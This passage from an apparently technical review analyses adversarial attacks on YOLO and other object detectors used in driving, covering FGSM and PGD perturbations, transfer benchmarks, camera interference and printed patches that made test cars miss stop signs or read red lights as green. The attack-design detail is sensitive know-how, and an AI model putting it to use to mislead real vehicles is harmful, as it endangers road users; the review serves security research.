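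| EBAD, ε = 50 | 50 | 20,282 | 0.62 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.31 |
| PhantomSponges | 90 | 9,746 | 0.23 |

They concluded that the largest pixel change (L∞), the usual measure, is a poor guide to visibility. Their main example is OSFD, which has the smallest L∞ value in the table but on inspection is not the least visible attack. Its LPIPS distance is nearly twice that of EBAD at ε = 10.

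That example is weaker than it looks because OSFD resizes images. Winter and colleagues measured L∞ before returning the images to their original size, and L2 and LPIPS afterwards. The test photographs are at most 500 pixels on a side, and changing every value in a 500 × 500 image by 7 gives an L2 norm of about 6,060. The measured L2 norm of 8,256 must therefore include differences introduced by resizing, which may also have raised the LPIPS distance.

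Other rows support the conclusion without this complication. CAA at ε = 10 has a larger L∞ value than EBAD at ε = 30 (43.5 versus 30) but a third of its LPIPS distance. A few strongly altered pixels can be less noticeable than a moderate change across the whole image. The L2 norm follows LPIPS much more closely and gives the same order except for CAA at ε = 30.

The symbol ε in the table has two meanings. In EBAD it limits the total change, but in CAA it limits each step of the calculation. At ε = 10, the maximum change is capped at 10 in EBAD but averages 43.5 in CAA. Two papers that both report attacks at ε = 10 may therefore have changed their images by very different amounts.

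Winter and colleagues judged by eye that perturbations with an average LPIPS below 0.2 were hard to notice and that those above 0.3 were visibly flawed. They did not test this with a panel of viewers, and LPIPS values varied widely between images within each attack. An attacker may not care whether the noise is visible if software acts on the camera's output before anyone looks at it.

None of these norms suits a printed patch, which is visible by design. Studies often report the patch's area relative to the object instead, and *AdvScene* uses a default of 20%. A success rate measured at that size is weak evidence of how well a patch half as large would work.

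## Perturbations spread across the whole image

A whole-image attack changes nearly every pixel of a frame by a small amount. The attacker looks for the changes that raise the detector's loss L most without exceeding the budget ε. A colour frame of 640 × 640 pixels contains 1,228,800 values, too many to search at random, so attackers use the gradient, which gives how fast the loss changes with each value. Training a detector requires nearly the same calculation, so software that can train a YOLO model can also compute this gradient.

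### One large step or several small ones

The simplest method uses the gradient once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign is +1 where raising a pixel value increases the loss and −1 where lowering it does. Every pixel value moves by the full budget, even if its own effect is tiny, because the budget limits each value separately and the attacker gains nothing by holding back.

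Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such small changes can have a large effect. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If n values each change by ε in the worst direction, the sum shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only ε.

Suppose a linear model has 1,228,800 inputs with weights of size 0.0001, and each input can change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The weighted sum can then shift by up to 3.69. If the sum started at 2.0, which the usual logistic function converts to a score of 0.88, it can fall to −1.69. The score then drops to 0.16, well below a detection threshold of 0.3, and the model no longer reports the object. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the sum by only about 0.003, because its effects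 on different pixels mostly cancel.

Real detectors are not linear, and the gradient changes as the image changes. A direction that raises the loss at first may lower it later. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one:

x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t)))].

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits the method to Madry and colleagues and describes it as the standard attack for evaluating defences. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget.

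An example with only two pixel values shows the difference. Let a and b be the changes to them, with a budget of 8 brightness steps out of 255, and let the loss rise by 2a + b − 0.3ab. At the start, raising either value increases the loss, so FGSM sets both changes to 8 and the loss rises by 16 + 8 − 19.2 = 4.8. PGD with a step size of 2, starting from the unchanged image, takes a different route:

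| Step | a | b | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 8 | −2 | 18.8 |
| 8 | 8 | −8 | 27.2 |

After step 2, raising b further would lower the loss, so PGD starts lowering b instead. At step 5, a would reach 10, but the projection returns it to 8. With the same budget, PGD raises the loss more than five times as much as FGSM does. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst possible change, so a detector that withstands it may still fail against a stronger attack.

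### Which part of the loss to attack

In YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, the loss is the sum of classification, localisation and objectness terms. The classification term grows as the class scores move away from the true label. The localisation term in YOLOv4 is 1 − IoU plus penalties for a misplaced centre and a wrong shape. The objectness term is −log C for a candidate that should contain an object and −log(1 − C) for one that should not, where C is the objectness score. Pushing C from 0.9 to 0.1 on a real pedestrian, or from 0.1 to 0.9 on a patch of empty road, raises this term from 0.11 to 2.30.

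The classification and localisation losses cover only the candidates that training matches to a real object, whereas the objectness loss covers every candidate in the image. An attack on the objectness loss can therefore hide real objects and produce false detections at the same time.

Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, compared the three terms on YOLOv4, using KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car, and the COCO images that contain traffic-related classes. On clean images, the detector scored 80.10 mAP@50 on KITTI and 66.10 on the COCO images. The table gives the points of mAP lost at a perturbation budget of 8 out of 255, with ten steps for PGD.

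| Images | Method | Localisation | Classification | Objectness | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | FGSM | 10.44 | 9.65 | 27.31 | 22.04 |
| KITTI | PGD | 10.66 | 9.59 | 55.83 | 55.48 |
| COCO traffic | FGSM | 3.30 | 3.22 | 12.45 | 12.33 |
| COCO traffic | PGD | 3.24 | 3.58 | 47.08 | 46.88 |

Attacking objectness did by far the most damage of the three terms. Even at a budget of 2, which is too small to notice, the PGD version lowered mAP on KITTI by 42.64 points, more than half of the clean score. Choi and Tian describe the objectness attack as 45.17% more effective than attacks on the other two terms on KITTI and 43.50% more effective on the COCO images, but these figures are differences in mAP points (55.83 − 10.66 and 47.08 − 3.58). The objectness attack did about 5 times as much damage as the others on KITTI and 13 times as much on the COCO images.

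However, an attacker gains almost nothing by targeting objectness alone, since raising the whole loss with PGD did nearly as much damage on both sets of images. The results show that earlier attacks had left out an important term, objectness.

The classification attack was weak, and ten steps did no more damage on KITTI than one, which is unusual for PGD. One possible reason is that the classification term ignores most duplicate candidates. If the attack spoils the label of the matched candidate, a neighbouring box with the correct label can take its place. The attack may therefore have failed because it targeted labels poorly, not because YOLO's labels are hard to change.

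The 2022 result matters mainly for products that run YOLOX or an older YOLO version with an objectness score, because newer Ultralytics models don't have one.

### An attack that depends on one copy of a model

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, had already shown how to steer a detector towards a chosen kind of error. Their Targeted adversarial Objectness Gradient attacks keep the detector's parameters fixed and adjust the image until the output matches an answer the attacker supplies, whereas training adjusts the parameters to produce the correct answer for a fixed image. The attacker supplies an empty list to hide every object, or the detector's own boxes with false labels to change the labels. To invent objects, the attacker instead pushes the output away from the detector's original list.

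The hiding attack, using ten steps and a perturbation budget of about 8 out of 255, lowered one YOLOv3 model from 83.43 to 0.31 mAP on Pascal VOC, an older collection of labelled photographs. An attack that replaced each label with the one the detector considered least likely lowered the model's score to 1.73 mAP. SSD, another one-stage detector, still scored between 5.58 and 9.90 mAP under the hiding attack, depending on its input size.

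These were all white-box results. Chow and colleagues used example images to illustrate transfer to other models, but the attack failed to transfer on some of them. Winter and colleagues later measured transfer by running TOG against the YOLOv3 implementation it was built on, then testing the same attacked images on the YOLOv3 in MMDetection, a widely used open-source toolkit. In their untargeted version, any kind of error counts as a success.

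| TOG variant | mAP, implementation attacked | mAP, YOLOv3 in MMDetection |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.72 | 75.84 |
| Untargeted | 1.88 | 59.47 |
| Hides objects | 17.22 | 66.87 |
| Invents objects | 37.09 | 68.15 |
| Changes labels to the second most likely | 20.53 | 70.24 |
| Changes labels to the least likely | 16.44 | 69.68 |

The untargeted attack reduced accuracy by 98% on the model it was built on, but by only 22% on another implementation of the same architecture. Two implementations can differ in their trained parameters and in how they resize an image or scale its colours, and a finely tuned perturbation may depend on all of these. The comparison does not separate their effects.

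Knowing that a camera runs YOLOv3 helps an attacker much less than having the exact weights and image preprocessing. A product that uses downloaded weights unchanged is closer to the first column of results, and one whose maker retrained the model is probably closer to the second.

### Seven detectors under the same attacks

TOG is an old attack, and newer ones aim for transfer. Winter and colleagues built a benchmark to compare them, with seven detectors trained on COCO and tested on the 2007 Pascal VOC test set. They chose four attacks, three of which tailor a new perturbation to each image:

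- CAA (Context-Aware Transfer Attack) changes labels. It makes use of which objects tend to appear together and where, and it builds one perturbation against several models at once.
- EBAD (Ensemble-based Black-box Attacks on Dense Prediction) also changes labels with the help of several models. It repeatedly queries a victim model for its loss and adjusts how much each of the other models contributes.
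- OSFD (Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion) causes errors of any kind. It suppresses the internal features that matter most to the detector and amplifies those around them.

CAA and EBAD used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, the models from which an attack is built. EBAD's victim was one of these two models. The remaining attack, Phantom Sponges, applies one fixed pattern to every image and is meant mainly to slow the detector down. It reduced the detectors' mAP by 2% to 19%.

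The table gives the relative drop in mAP, in percent. "W" marks a white-box result, where the attacker used that detector to build the attack. All other figures are transfer results. The EBAD column is for the version that queried YOLOv3.

| Detector | Clean mAP | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 30 | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 92.1 W | 74.5 W | 91.3 W | 70.4 | 67.3 |
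| YOLOX-l | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| FCOS | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | 95.7 W | 72.5 W | 90.7 | 95.7 W | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 W |
| DETR | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| DINO | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

YOLOX's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. CAA reduced its accuracy by only 10.6%, even though CAA had access to YOLOv3, a detector from the same family. OSFD, also built on YOLOv3, reduced it by 84.3%. An evaluation using only CAA and EBAD would have overstated YOLOX's robustness.

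The table does not support the idea that one-stage detectors are inherently easier to fool, though it allows only a partial test. The fairest comparison is between YOLOv3 and the two-stage Faster R-CNN, because the attacker had white-box access to both. CAA lowered YOLOv3's score by 92.1% and Faster R-CNN's by 95.7%. OSFD, built on each detector in turn, lowered them by 91.3% and 95.7%. EBAD lowered YOLOv3's score by more than Faster R-CNN's, 74.5% against 67.1%, when the attack was built on the same detector it targeted. These differences are small and inconsistent, and the two detectors also have different feature extractors.

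DINO, a detector built entirely on transformers, kept most of its accuracy throughout. However, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that DINO and YOLOX look robust partly because they never built an attack on either model. A white-box attack on DINO could give a very different result. DETR also uses a transformer, yet it lost around 90% of its accuracy under OSFD.

A more specific explanation is the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. DETR uses an ordinary convolutional backbone, ResNet-50, as do FCOS and Faster R-CNN, and all three lost more than 93% to OSFD built on Faster R-CNN. DINO uses a transformer backbone, Swin, and the most damaging attack on it was built on Mask R-CNN with a smaller version of Swin.

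*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found the same pattern across different tasks. An attack on a Faster R-CNN lowered its mAP from 30.2 to 0.18. The same images lowered the score of a model that outlines objects, built on the same backbone, from 19.8 to 1.5. Two models in one car may therefore fail together if they share a backbone, even if they do different jobs. Attacks can also transfer without a shared backbone, since OSFD built on YOLOv3 reduced Mask R-CNN's accuracy by 85.5%.

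### Newer versions and larger models

The newest YOLO in that benchmark dates from 2021. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024) tested five sizes of YOLOv8, from nano (n) to extra-large (x). Their attack follows the gradient of the whole loss, changes only the pixels inside detected boxes and repeats until it reaches a chosen success rate or amount of distortion. The table shows some of their results on COCO, in mAP at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

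| Detector tested | Clean | Attack built on YOLOv8n | Attack built on YOLOv8x |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 25.04 | 0.06 | 1.42 |
| YOLOv8s | 33.26 | 18.12 | 2.93 |
| YOLOv8m | 36.98 | 25.19 | 5.47 |
| YOLOv8x | 40.02 | 29.52 | 0.05 |
| Faster R-CNN | 27.90 | 13.57 | 5.32 |

When the attacker had access to the model, accuracy fell almost to zero at every model size. When the images were instead built on the nano model and transferred, the small model (s) lost 46% of its accuracy, the medium model (m) 32% and the extra-large model 26%. Because these models were all tested on the same images, this is reasonable evidence that larger YOLOv8 models resist transferred attacks better.

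The attack built on the extra-large model, YOLOv8x, appears to transfer better. This may be because it exploits a more general weakness, or simply because it changes the image more. Pham and colleagues set no fixed limit on how far each pixel could change, and the attack added more distortion when its target model was larger. On one example image, the similarity between the original and attacked versions was 0.9996 for the nano model and 0.9436 for the extra-large one, where 1 is a perfect match. Comparing the attacks at equal distortion would show which explanation is right.

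Transfer between YOLO models can be much weaker when the budget is fixed. In *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025) trained a large and a small variant of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 on each of seven combinations of three ship datasets, which gave 42 models. They used each model to attack all 42, making 1,764 attacks. They chose the version of TOG that makes a detector report objects that aren't there, with a budget of 8 out of 255 and ten steps.

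Attacks lowered mAP@50 by an average of only 9% to 11%, depending on the attacker's architecture. The loss was larger when the attacker's model and the victim had some training images in common, averaging about 13% for attacks built on YOLOv5 and YOLOv8. When the attacker's model was trained on a single dataset that the victim had not used, average losses ranged from 2% to 7%. Without shared data, the choice of YOLO architecture made no statistically significant difference.

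Most downloaded YOLOv8 models were trained on COCO, as were all the models that Pham and colleagues attacked. The shared training data may have helped their attack transfer, along with the larger changes to the image. A manufacturer that trains on private images may gain some protection from that alone, but the ship experiment is limited evidence for this because Manasut and colleagues merged all vessels into one class and used a single type of attack, and mAP can understate the effect of false boxes.

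Two 2026 studies include newer YOLO versions, but neither tests a whole-image attack with a fixed perturbation budget. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) compared YOLO models on patterns made of coloured cells. The large YOLOv9e was the most robust, with its average precision falling by 0.18 on average. The tiny YOLOv12n came next with a fall of 0.27, so size is evidently not the only factor in robustness.

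*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) combined patches made for image classifiers with natural noise and tested the combination on COCO. YOLOv8 lost 57% of its mAP, YOLOv9 33%, YOLOv10 49% and YOLOv11 44%, compared with 43% for Faster R-CNN. Robustness did not improve steadily from one YOLO version to the next. The patch alone lowered YOLOv11's mAP only from 45.66 to 41.51, and adding noise lowered it to 25.54, so these losses mostly reflect sensitivity to noise.

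Patches also show that transfer can depend on direction. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of pedestrian detection by roadside cameras, patches built on YOLO models succeeded against Faster R-CNN in only 4% to 30% of cases. Patches built on a transformer detector succeeded against YOLO models in about 74% of cases, while the reverse transfer succeeded in 16% to 62%. OSFD's 90.7% drop when moving from YOLOv3 to Faster R-CNN is therefore specific to that attack, not a general rule about the two architectures.

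### How a perturbation could reach a real camera

All the whole-image attacks described so far altered stored image files. To use one against a working system, an attacker has to change the image between the lens and the detector. The most direct way is to break into the camera, the network that carries its video or the computer that runs the detector.

Someone with that much control often has simpler options, such as replaying old footage or deleting detections from the output. A faint perturbation has one advantage over these: the live picture and the recording still look normal to a guard. The threat is most plausible where an attacker can alter the video but not the detector's software.

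The time needed to compute a perturbation is a serious obstacle. On the graphics processor that Winter and colleagues used, EBAD took 17 seconds per image, OSFD 44 and CAA 84, all far longer than the gap between two video frames. The TOG hiding attack was faster but still took 0.37 seconds in the original study.

An attacker can avoid the delay by preparing one universal perturbation and adding it to every frame. Chow and colleagues spent eight hours computing such a pattern, which they could then apply in 1.4 milliseconds. Universal patterns were less effective than tailored ones but still lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 83.43 to 14.16. The team trained the pattern on the victim model, so the result does not show that it would work against an unknown detector. They called the attack black-box because the attacker does not need the model while applying the pattern.

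The pattern must also survive any processing applied to the video before it reaches the network. Resizing alone undid most of one attack on DETR, as described earlier, and Winter and colleagues note that JPEG compression can also weaken perturbations by accident. These steps make attacks harder but are not a reliable defence, because an attacker who knows them can account for them when computing the perturbation.

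Attackers can use electromagnetic interference to disrupt a camera's images without access to the software. Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, studied signals that disturb the circuit between a camera's sensor and its processor. The camera sends the image row by row. If interference destroys some rows, the processor assigns the wrong colours to parts of the picture, which produces coloured strips across it. According to earlier work they cite, a credit-card-sized device near a car's camera can do this while the car is running.

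Liao and colleagues combined a small set of real attacks with a large simulation. For the real attacks, they used 100 COCO images that another team had rephotographed under interference at three strengths. For the simulation, they imitated the strips in software. They compared the effects on a range of detectors, including YOLOv3 and YOLOX, and found no statistically significant difference between real and simulated attacks. This is encouraging for the simulation, but a test on 100 images can miss a moderate difference.

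They then added simulated strips to 10,000 road images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving video. The table shows mAP@50 in clear weather for two models that detect traffic objects and mark the drivable road.

| Model | No attack | Mild (1–6 strips) | Moderate (7–12) | Severe (13–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOP | 0.755 | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.255 |
| A-YOLOM, based on YOLOv8 | 0.796 | 0.696 | 0.474 | 0.291 |

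Severe interference removed about two thirds of the detection accuracy of both models. Marking the drivable area suffered much less, and YOLOP's overlap with the true area fell only from 0.913 to 0.807. The test used a different random quarter of the images for each interference strength, which adds some uncertainty to the comparison, but the differences are too large and regular for sampling to explain them.

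These strips are plainly visible and resemble a camera fault more than the faint patterns that FGSM or PGD produces. Nobody had optimised them against a detector. The study shows that interference can seriously damage detection, but not that an attacker could deliver a finely calculated perturbation this way. It tested separate images rather than a moving car, so it does not establish how long the detector would miss an object or whether the car's other sensors would compensate.

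Light and sound can reach a camera from farther away. Liao and colleagues review experiments in which a strong light temporarily blinded a camera, a laser changed the apparent colour of a traffic light, and ultrasound blurred the picture by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser. Pulsed light can be more selective than a steady beam because many cameras read their rows one after another, so a light that flashes faster than the frame rate brightens some rows and leaves others unchanged. This gives an attacker some control over where the bands appear, but far less than the per-pixel control that the benchmark attacks assume.

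## Printed patterns on signs, traffic lights and cars

A printed patch avoids the main obstacles to whole-image attacks. The attacker needs no access to the camera's video because the pattern is part of the scene. The attacker can also compute the pattern long before any car arrives, but controls only a small part of each frame.

### Designing a patch

Wu and colleagues write the attacked image as

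x′ = M ⊙ A(P) + (1 − M) ⊙ x,

where x is the original image, P is the patch and A is the transformation that scales, tilts and positions it. The mask M is 1 at every pixel that the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Inside the mask, the patch replaces the picture completely, with no budget ε to restrain it. Outside the mask, nothing changes.

The attacker adjusts P to minimise a loss. In a hiding attack, the main term is the detector's confidence in the target object. In a mislabelling attack, the main term falls as the score for the wrong class rises. Attackers usually add a smoothness term called total variation, which sums the differences between neighbouring pixels:

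TV(P) = Σ (|P(i, j+1) − P(i, j)| + |P(i+1, j) − P(i, j)|).

The differences between neighbouring pixels add up to 3 in a row with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 and to 1 in a row with the values 0, 0, 1, 1. Penalising high totals favours larger areas of colour, which stay distinct when a distant camera blends neighbouring points into one pixel. A printability term penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, because the printer would substitute other colours and could spoil the pattern.

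Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, designed a single patch against both YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and pasted it onto objects in COCO images. YOLOv5 scored 23.6 mAP with this patch and 53.8 with a plain white one. SSD, which was not used in designing the patch, scored 32.1 with it and 52.1 with the white one. The pattern therefore lowered scores far more than covering part of the object did. Removing the smoothness term made the patch clearly weaker against Faster R-CNN (37.8 mAP instead of 29.3) but hardly changed its effect on the other two detectors.

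Those scores all come from digital images. Zhu and colleagues also placed patches on trucks in a driving simulator and photographed printed ones on real vehicles and people. They state that the patch achieves high success rates in the physical world, but they show only example pictures from these tests and report no success rates for them.

### Why a pattern works only over part of the approach

A patch designed for one photograph would probably fail as soon as the car moved. Attackers deal with this through expectation over transformation (EOT), which means minimising the average loss over many random viewing conditions:

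minimise E[L(x′)] over random sizes, angles, brightness levels and backgrounds.

At each step of the calculation, the software draws a new set of conditions, applies the patch under those conditions and adjusts it to lower the loss. For example, a study of traffic lights described below used rotations of up to 5 degrees around two axes and 10 degrees around the third, with brightness between 0.4 and 1.6 times the original. The resulting patch does well on average but can be weak under some of the conditions it was meant to cover.

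Size varies most during an approach. For a simple camera, an object's size in the image is s = fL/D, where f is the focal length, L the real size and D the distance. A sign that is 20 pixels wide at 40 metres is 40 pixels wide at 20 metres and 80 at 10 metres. At constant speed, a car takes twice as long to travel from 40 to 20 metres as from 20 to 10, but the sign grows by only 20 pixels in the first stretch and by 40 in the second. The camera therefore records four times as many frames per pixel of growth in the first stretch. In general, the number of frames at a given size is proportional to 1/s².

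Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* that earlier attacks drew sign sizes uniformly, which gave too much weight to large, close signs. They also showed in simulation that training a patch on a wider range of sizes can make it worse. A patch trained on signs 30 to 100 pixels wide hid the sign from YOLOv2 in 68.3% of frames at 10 to 15 metres, but in only 6.7% at 4 to 5 metres. A patch trained on sizes from 30 to 416 pixels hid it in 0% of frames at 10 to 15 metres and 98.6% at 4 to 5 metres.

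Results were similarly patchy in a test with a real car. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, the car approached a printed stop sign from 50 metres away. The sign fooled the object detector at 25 and 20 metres. A segmentation model, which outlines objects, still found the sign at both distances because the researchers had optimised the print against the detector alone.

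### From stop signs to traffic lights

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) traces printed attacks on stop signs back to 2017, when an attack replaced the whole face of the sign with a poster. RP2 (2018) used stickers and also worked on models its designers had not attacked. SIB (2019) could either hide a real sign or make a detector report a false one. FTE (2022) also fooled one unnamed commercial car.

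*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that its altered speed-limit signs consistently misled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving.

The old sticker attack still works against some undefended models. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test in which two printed bars covered about 19% of a real 35 mph sign. Four ordinary image classifiers read the sign correctly in only 6 of 16 photographs. But the photographs were taken from less than 5 metres away, too close for a car at normal speed to respond in time, and a classifier, unlike a YOLO detector, does not have to find the sign first.

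Traffic lights are harder to attack than signs because they are difficult to cover and a single patch has to work as the light changes. Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (*Fool the Stoplight*, 2025) placed a patch directly below the light, where posters often hang on the pole. They aimed to make the detector classify a red light as green while leaving its bounding box in place. They trained the patches with full access to YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 models on four datasets.

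| Dataset | Classes | Training / test images | Average size of a light in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSTLD | 4 | 5,093 / 8,334 | 11 × 23 |
| LISA | 7 | 12,775 / 3,348 | 35 × 56 |
| HDTLR | 16 | 4,188 / 1,098 | 20 × 55 |
| DTLD | 20 | 28,525 / 12,453 | 16 × 51 |

BSTLD was the easiest dataset to attack, which Pavlitska and colleagues attribute to its small number of classes. On LISA and HDTLR, the patch sometimes hid the light or made the detector report a light on the patch itself. YOLOv7 was slightly more vulnerable than YOLOv8. The researchers attribute this to YOLOv8's better data augmentation and stronger regularisation (training methods that keep a model from relying too closely on its examples), but they did not test this explanation. They give no success percentages, so the size of the difference is unknown.

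Printed patches were first tested on a mobile traffic light of the kind used at roadworks, with YOLOv7 as the detector because it had the best accuracy on clean pictures of that light. A patch 45 centimetres wide stopped hiding the red light from the detector as the distance grew, while patches of 60 and 75 centimetres worked about equally well. Adding a loss term to keep the bounding box in place produced a patch that made the detector classify red lights as green in digital images. When printed, the same patch only hid the red light.

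The final test used an automated Audi Q5 on a closed site, with patches up to 80 centimetres wide. The car ran YOLOv8x, so no physical test compares the two versions directly. Its software combined detections from several frames and two camera streams with a map of the traffic lights. It ignored detections of lights that did not exist, and treated a light the detector missed as "unknown". When several lights governed the car's lane, one unaltered light was enough for the right decision.

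At a single light, the patch only slightly reduced the software's confidence under a bright sky, but under cloud it sometimes made the software read red as green. When the attack succeeded, the car kept its speed and ran the red light. Closer to the light, the output sometimes alternated between red and green, and the car switched between keeping its speed and braking fully. Within 2 metres the software always detected red again, but the car then stopped past the line, inside the intersection.

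This is rare direct evidence that a printed patch can change what a self-driving car does. However, the attackers knew the model and trained on images of the lights at the site. The stated test distances of 1 to 7 metres are also hard to reconcile with the report that the correct colour began to return below 7 metres. The patch might need redesigning for Autoware, which crops the image to the light's box and uses a separate network to classify the colour. A patch below the light would lie mostly outside that crop.

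### Whether a missed sign becomes a traffic violation

Most patch studies measure only the detector's output, but Wang, Luo and colleagues also simulated how missed detections affect the car's behaviour. They printed five earlier attacks on full-size stop signs and filmed the signs from 45 to 4 metres, placing them at the roadside as on a real road. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands, then reproduced those rates in a driving simulator by randomly dropping detections. The simulated car had a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and speed control from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

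None of the five attacks made the car pass the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, with ten runs at each speed, even though their average success rates against the detector were as high as 71.2%.

Part of this gap arises because the success rate includes signs the detector would have missed without an attack. RP2 had a 71.2% success rate against YOLOv2, but YOLOv2 never detected even the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, and its average miss rate over the same nine bands was 66.4% without any attack. RP2 therefore added only about 5 percentage points. For FTE against YOLOv5, the rate was 41.0% with the attack and 26.0% without it.

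A tracker that has registered the sign keeps it through short gaps in detection, so an attack has to prevent detection until the car can no longer stop in time. Wang, Luo and colleagues used this to design a better attack, SysAdv. It samples sign sizes s with probability proportional to 1/s², and trains only on distances between the point where the detector first finds the sign and the car's braking distance. The table shows how often YOLOv5 missed the sign.

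| Distance | No attack | FTE | FTE with SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20–25 m | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25–30 m | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30–35 m | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |

At 35 miles per hour, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 20 metres to stop. SysAdv hides the sign almost completely until the car is that close, and the car ran the stop sign in all ten simulated runs. At 30 miles per hour the car needs 15 metres, and the violation rate was 80%. At 25 miles per hour it needs only about 10 metres, and the detector reliably finds the sign before the car is that close. A variant with a smoothness term had a violation rate of 10% at this speed. Across the attacks and speeds at which the car always obeyed an unaltered sign, violations rose from 0% to about 70%. Changing only the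 sizes gave 20%, and changing only the range gave 28%.

The 0% result for earlier attacks also depends on hard braking. When the researchers limited braking to 3.4 metres per second squared, the original FTE attack caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. Stopping from 35 miles per hour then takes about 36 metres, so the car has to recognise the sign when it appears much smaller in the image. An earlier printed T-shirt attack on pedestrian detection also led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and the SysAdv changes raised this to 82%.

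These simulations may still understate the danger because they dropped each detection at random, whereas real misses often come in runs, since consecutive frames look alike. If a tracker deletes a sign after five misses in a row and the detector misses half the frames independently, any five consecutive frames will all be misses about 3% of the time. The chance is much higher if the misses cluster. On the other hand, the attackers had full access to the detector, which they would be unlikely to have with a commercial car.

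### Commercial cars that remember signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested that harder case by driving four car models from 2023 and 2024 past printed stop signs and 25 mph signs, without knowing what software the cars used. They do not say which models they tested, but name five candidates from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai. They recreated three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, and built each one once against YOLOv5 and once against Faster R-CNN. They tested these six versions on the signs that each car supported, which made 30 combinations, and ran each combination three times.

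Only two combinations of attack and model worked, RP2 built on Faster R-CNN and SIB built on YOLOv5, and both hid the stop sign from the same car every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between research models. FTE failed against all four cars, although it had earlier succeeded against a commercial one.

One explanation is that some cars store a sign's type and position after detecting it. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and drove past where it had stood. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. A tracker typically drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

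With such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could store the sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate its success rate as

SysHA = Π f(i)^(d / nvt),

where f(i) is the share of frames in which the attack succeeds in distance band i, n is the number of bands, d is the distance at which the detector first finds an unaltered sign, v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time it needs to store a sign. The approach contains d/vt opportunities to store the sign, divided equally among the bands. A false sign needs only one such opportunity, so its success rate is

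SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − f(i))^(d / nvt).

Suppose there are three opportunities and an attack succeeds in 90%, 90% and 10% of frames during them, an average of 63%. A hiding attack must work at all three, so it would succeed only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1% of the time, while a false sign needs to work at only one and would succeed 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 99.1% of the time.

For printed stop signs and detectors that the attacker could fully inspect, the formula lowers RP2's success rate from 56.8% to 6.6%, FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2% and SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%. For attacks transferred to other detectors, it lowers the average success rate from 39.1% to 12.6%.

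However, memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted every attack and both successful attacks were against a car that had it. Differences between the commercial and public models may matter as much.

The researchers drove at 5 miles per hour for safety, which also favoured the cars by giving them many more chances to store the sign. With a detection distance of 30 metres and a storage time of half a second, an attack that succeeds in 90% of frames would hide the sign 57% of the time at 25 miles per hour, but only 6% at 5. These figures are rough because the formula treats the chances as independent, but some attacks that failed at the low test speed could work in traffic.

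### False signs benefit from the same memory

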